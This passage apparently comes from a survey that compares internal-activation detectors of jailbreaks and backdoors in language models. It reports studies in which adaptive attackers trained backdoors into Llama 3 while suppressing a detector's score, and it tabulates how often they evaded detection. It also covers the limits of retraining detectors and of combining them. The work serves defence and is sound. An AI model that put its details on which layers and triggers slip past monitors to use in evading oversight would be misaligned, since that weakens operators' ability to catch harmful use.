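MTK's threshold is another reason for doubt, because Zhang and colleagues set it on Dolly prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues found that at this threshold MTK flags far too many of real users' harmless prompts, and that recalibrating it on real traffic more than halved its TPR against ordinary GCG on Llama 2, though the TPR on Vicuna was still 92%. Neither paper reports how well MTK detects adaptive attacks at a recalibrated threshold, which an operator would need to know.

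MTK also misses some public attacks developed without knowledge of it, such as SAA on Llama 3. So on at least some models, some harmful prompts fall below its threshold, and an attacker with full access could start from one of those instead of from GCG.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their detector depends on jailbreak prompts following a different path through the layers from benign ones. They say that their own attacks failed to break it, but that a stronger attack might succeed by keeping a prompt close to benign examples throughout the network. Tehabsim and colleagues did not study adaptive attackers, but they note that earlier work has evaded monitors of internal representations.

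### Reading more layers

One response is to have the detector read more of the network, so that an attacker has to hide the signal in many places at once. The best evidence for this approach comes from Min and colleagues, who tested their anomaly detector, LCF, against an attacker who knew how it worked.

The attack used backdoors rather than a jailbreak prompt. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone trains into a model, and it appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. The attacker trained three backdoors into Llama 3 while also trying to keep LCF's score low. The triggers were a single token, a longer phrase that set a context, and an instruction at the start of the prompt.

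Min and colleagues compared the full version of LCF with a version that reads only the third-from-last layer. The table gives the share of attacks that got through, first for the full version and then for the single layer:

| Attacker's effort to evade | Single token | Context phrase | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Low | 0% / 27.5% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Medium | 15.5% / 97% | 2% / 98.5% | 0% / 35% |
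| High | 16.5% / 90% | 4% / 97% | 76.5% / 100% |

This is a fairer test of whether the number of layers matters than comparing HiddenDetect with MTK, because both versions read the same kind of signal and use the same calibration prompts. For two of the triggers, the single-layer version missed nearly all of the attacks at medium effort, while the full version stopped most of them.

Min and colleagues argue that evasion has a limit, because suppressing the signal at every layer eventually interferes with the backdoor itself. The results for the first two triggers fit this, since extra effort brought little more evasion. But with the instruction trigger, the full version stopped every attack at medium effort and missed three quarters of them at high effort, so any limit there is too high to protect the operator.

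The test didn't cover adaptive jailbreak prompts, which Min and colleagues leave to future work. LCF might do better against them, because someone who can only write prompts has less control over the model's hidden states than someone who can retrain it. But in Min and colleagues' measurements, jailbreaks and backdoors also stood out at different depths: GCG and DAN prompts most in the first six layers, role-play prompts somewhat later, and backdoors mostly in the middle or late layers.

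Covering the whole network can help even if no attacker adapts. On Qwen2.5-7B, the single-layer version of the detector missed an average of 14.2% of ordinary backdoor attacks, compared with 0.9% for the full version. On Gemma 2, however, the single-layer version did slightly better, missing 0.1% compared with 0.7%.

Reading all layers also raised the average false-positive rate on each of the four models, by up to 5 percentage points. For the three backdoors in the adaptive test, LCF's false-positive rate without adaptation was between 13% and 17.5%. Like MTK, LCF gets its good results while flagging far more harmless prompts than most operators would accept.

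HiddenDetect's failure shows that using more layers offers limited protection. HiddenDetect sums one signal over fourteen layers, so an attack that weakens that signal across the layers will generally lower the sum. More layers probably help only if the detector uses them to check more than one property, as LCF does when it tests whether the layers vary together as usual.

### Retraining on attacks that got through

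An operator can also collect the prompts that evaded the detector and add them to its training or reference data. The closest evidence is an experiment in which Tehabsim and colleagues gave MTK anchors that resembled SAA prompts, but nobody had adapted those attacks to the detector.

The added examples don't always have to be close copies. Tehabsim and colleagues also tried a shuffled and a random variant of the SAA-like anchors, with these results for SAA:

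| Anchors added | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 0.2% | 44% | 1% |
| SAA-like | 71% | 100% | 32% | 100% |
| Shuffled variant | 67% | 100% | 34% | 100% |
| Random variant | 38% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

On Llama 3 and Vicuna, all three sets worked equally well, which suggests that an operator could prepare for small changes to a known attack. The same method failed on Mistral, where the random variant removed what detection there was.

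Retraining can also weaken detection of other attacks. As with the SAA-like anchors, both variants lowered the average TPR for the other eleven attack families. With the random variant, it fell from 47% to 14% on Mistral and from 56% to 42% on Vicuna. An attacker who knows about the change can switch to a family that the detector now catches less often.

None of these three studies tests the more important case, in which the attacker adapts to the retrained detector. If the attacker can find new prompts faster than the operator can collect and label them, retraining will never catch up. For a classifier, each round adds constraints only around the signals that the last attack produced. Retraining may still be worthwhile against people who copy public jailbreaks, since most of them won't develop a new attack for each update.

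### Combining detectors

If detectors from different families have different weaknesses, one may catch a prompt designed to pass another. Results on ordinary attacks partly support this. With thresholds set on real traffic for a 5% false positive rate, GradSafe caught 81% of SAA prompts on Llama 2, while MTK missed most of them.

Zhang and colleagues could have tested the idea directly by running each set of adaptive prompts through the other detectors. They write that prompts which evaded the older detectors still had irregular paths through the layers, which suggests that MTK would flag many of them, but they report no detection rates. A perplexity filter might also have caught some, because GCG tends to produce improbable strings of tokens, but they don't report whether one did.

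Even good results from such a test would apply only to an attacker who prepared for one detector and then faced two. The results in the table above come from attacks on one detector at a time, so multiplying the miss rates could make a pair look safer than it is. If two detectors each missed 20% of the attacks aimed at them, and their misses were independent, the pair would miss 4%. But an attacker with full access can search for prompts that pass both, and the pair could then miss none of these attacks or a large share of them. The share depends on how many working jailbreaks can pass both detectors, which can't be calculated from their separate miss rates.

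Combining detectors also raises the false-alarm rate. If each of two detectors flags 5% of harmless prompts and the system blocks anything that either flags, it may block up to 10% of them. To stay within 5% overall, the operator has to tighten both thresholds, for instance to 2.5% each, and each detector then catches fewer attacks. The loss can be large. GradSafe detected 81% of SAA attacks on Llama 2 at a 5% false-alarm rate, but none at 1%.
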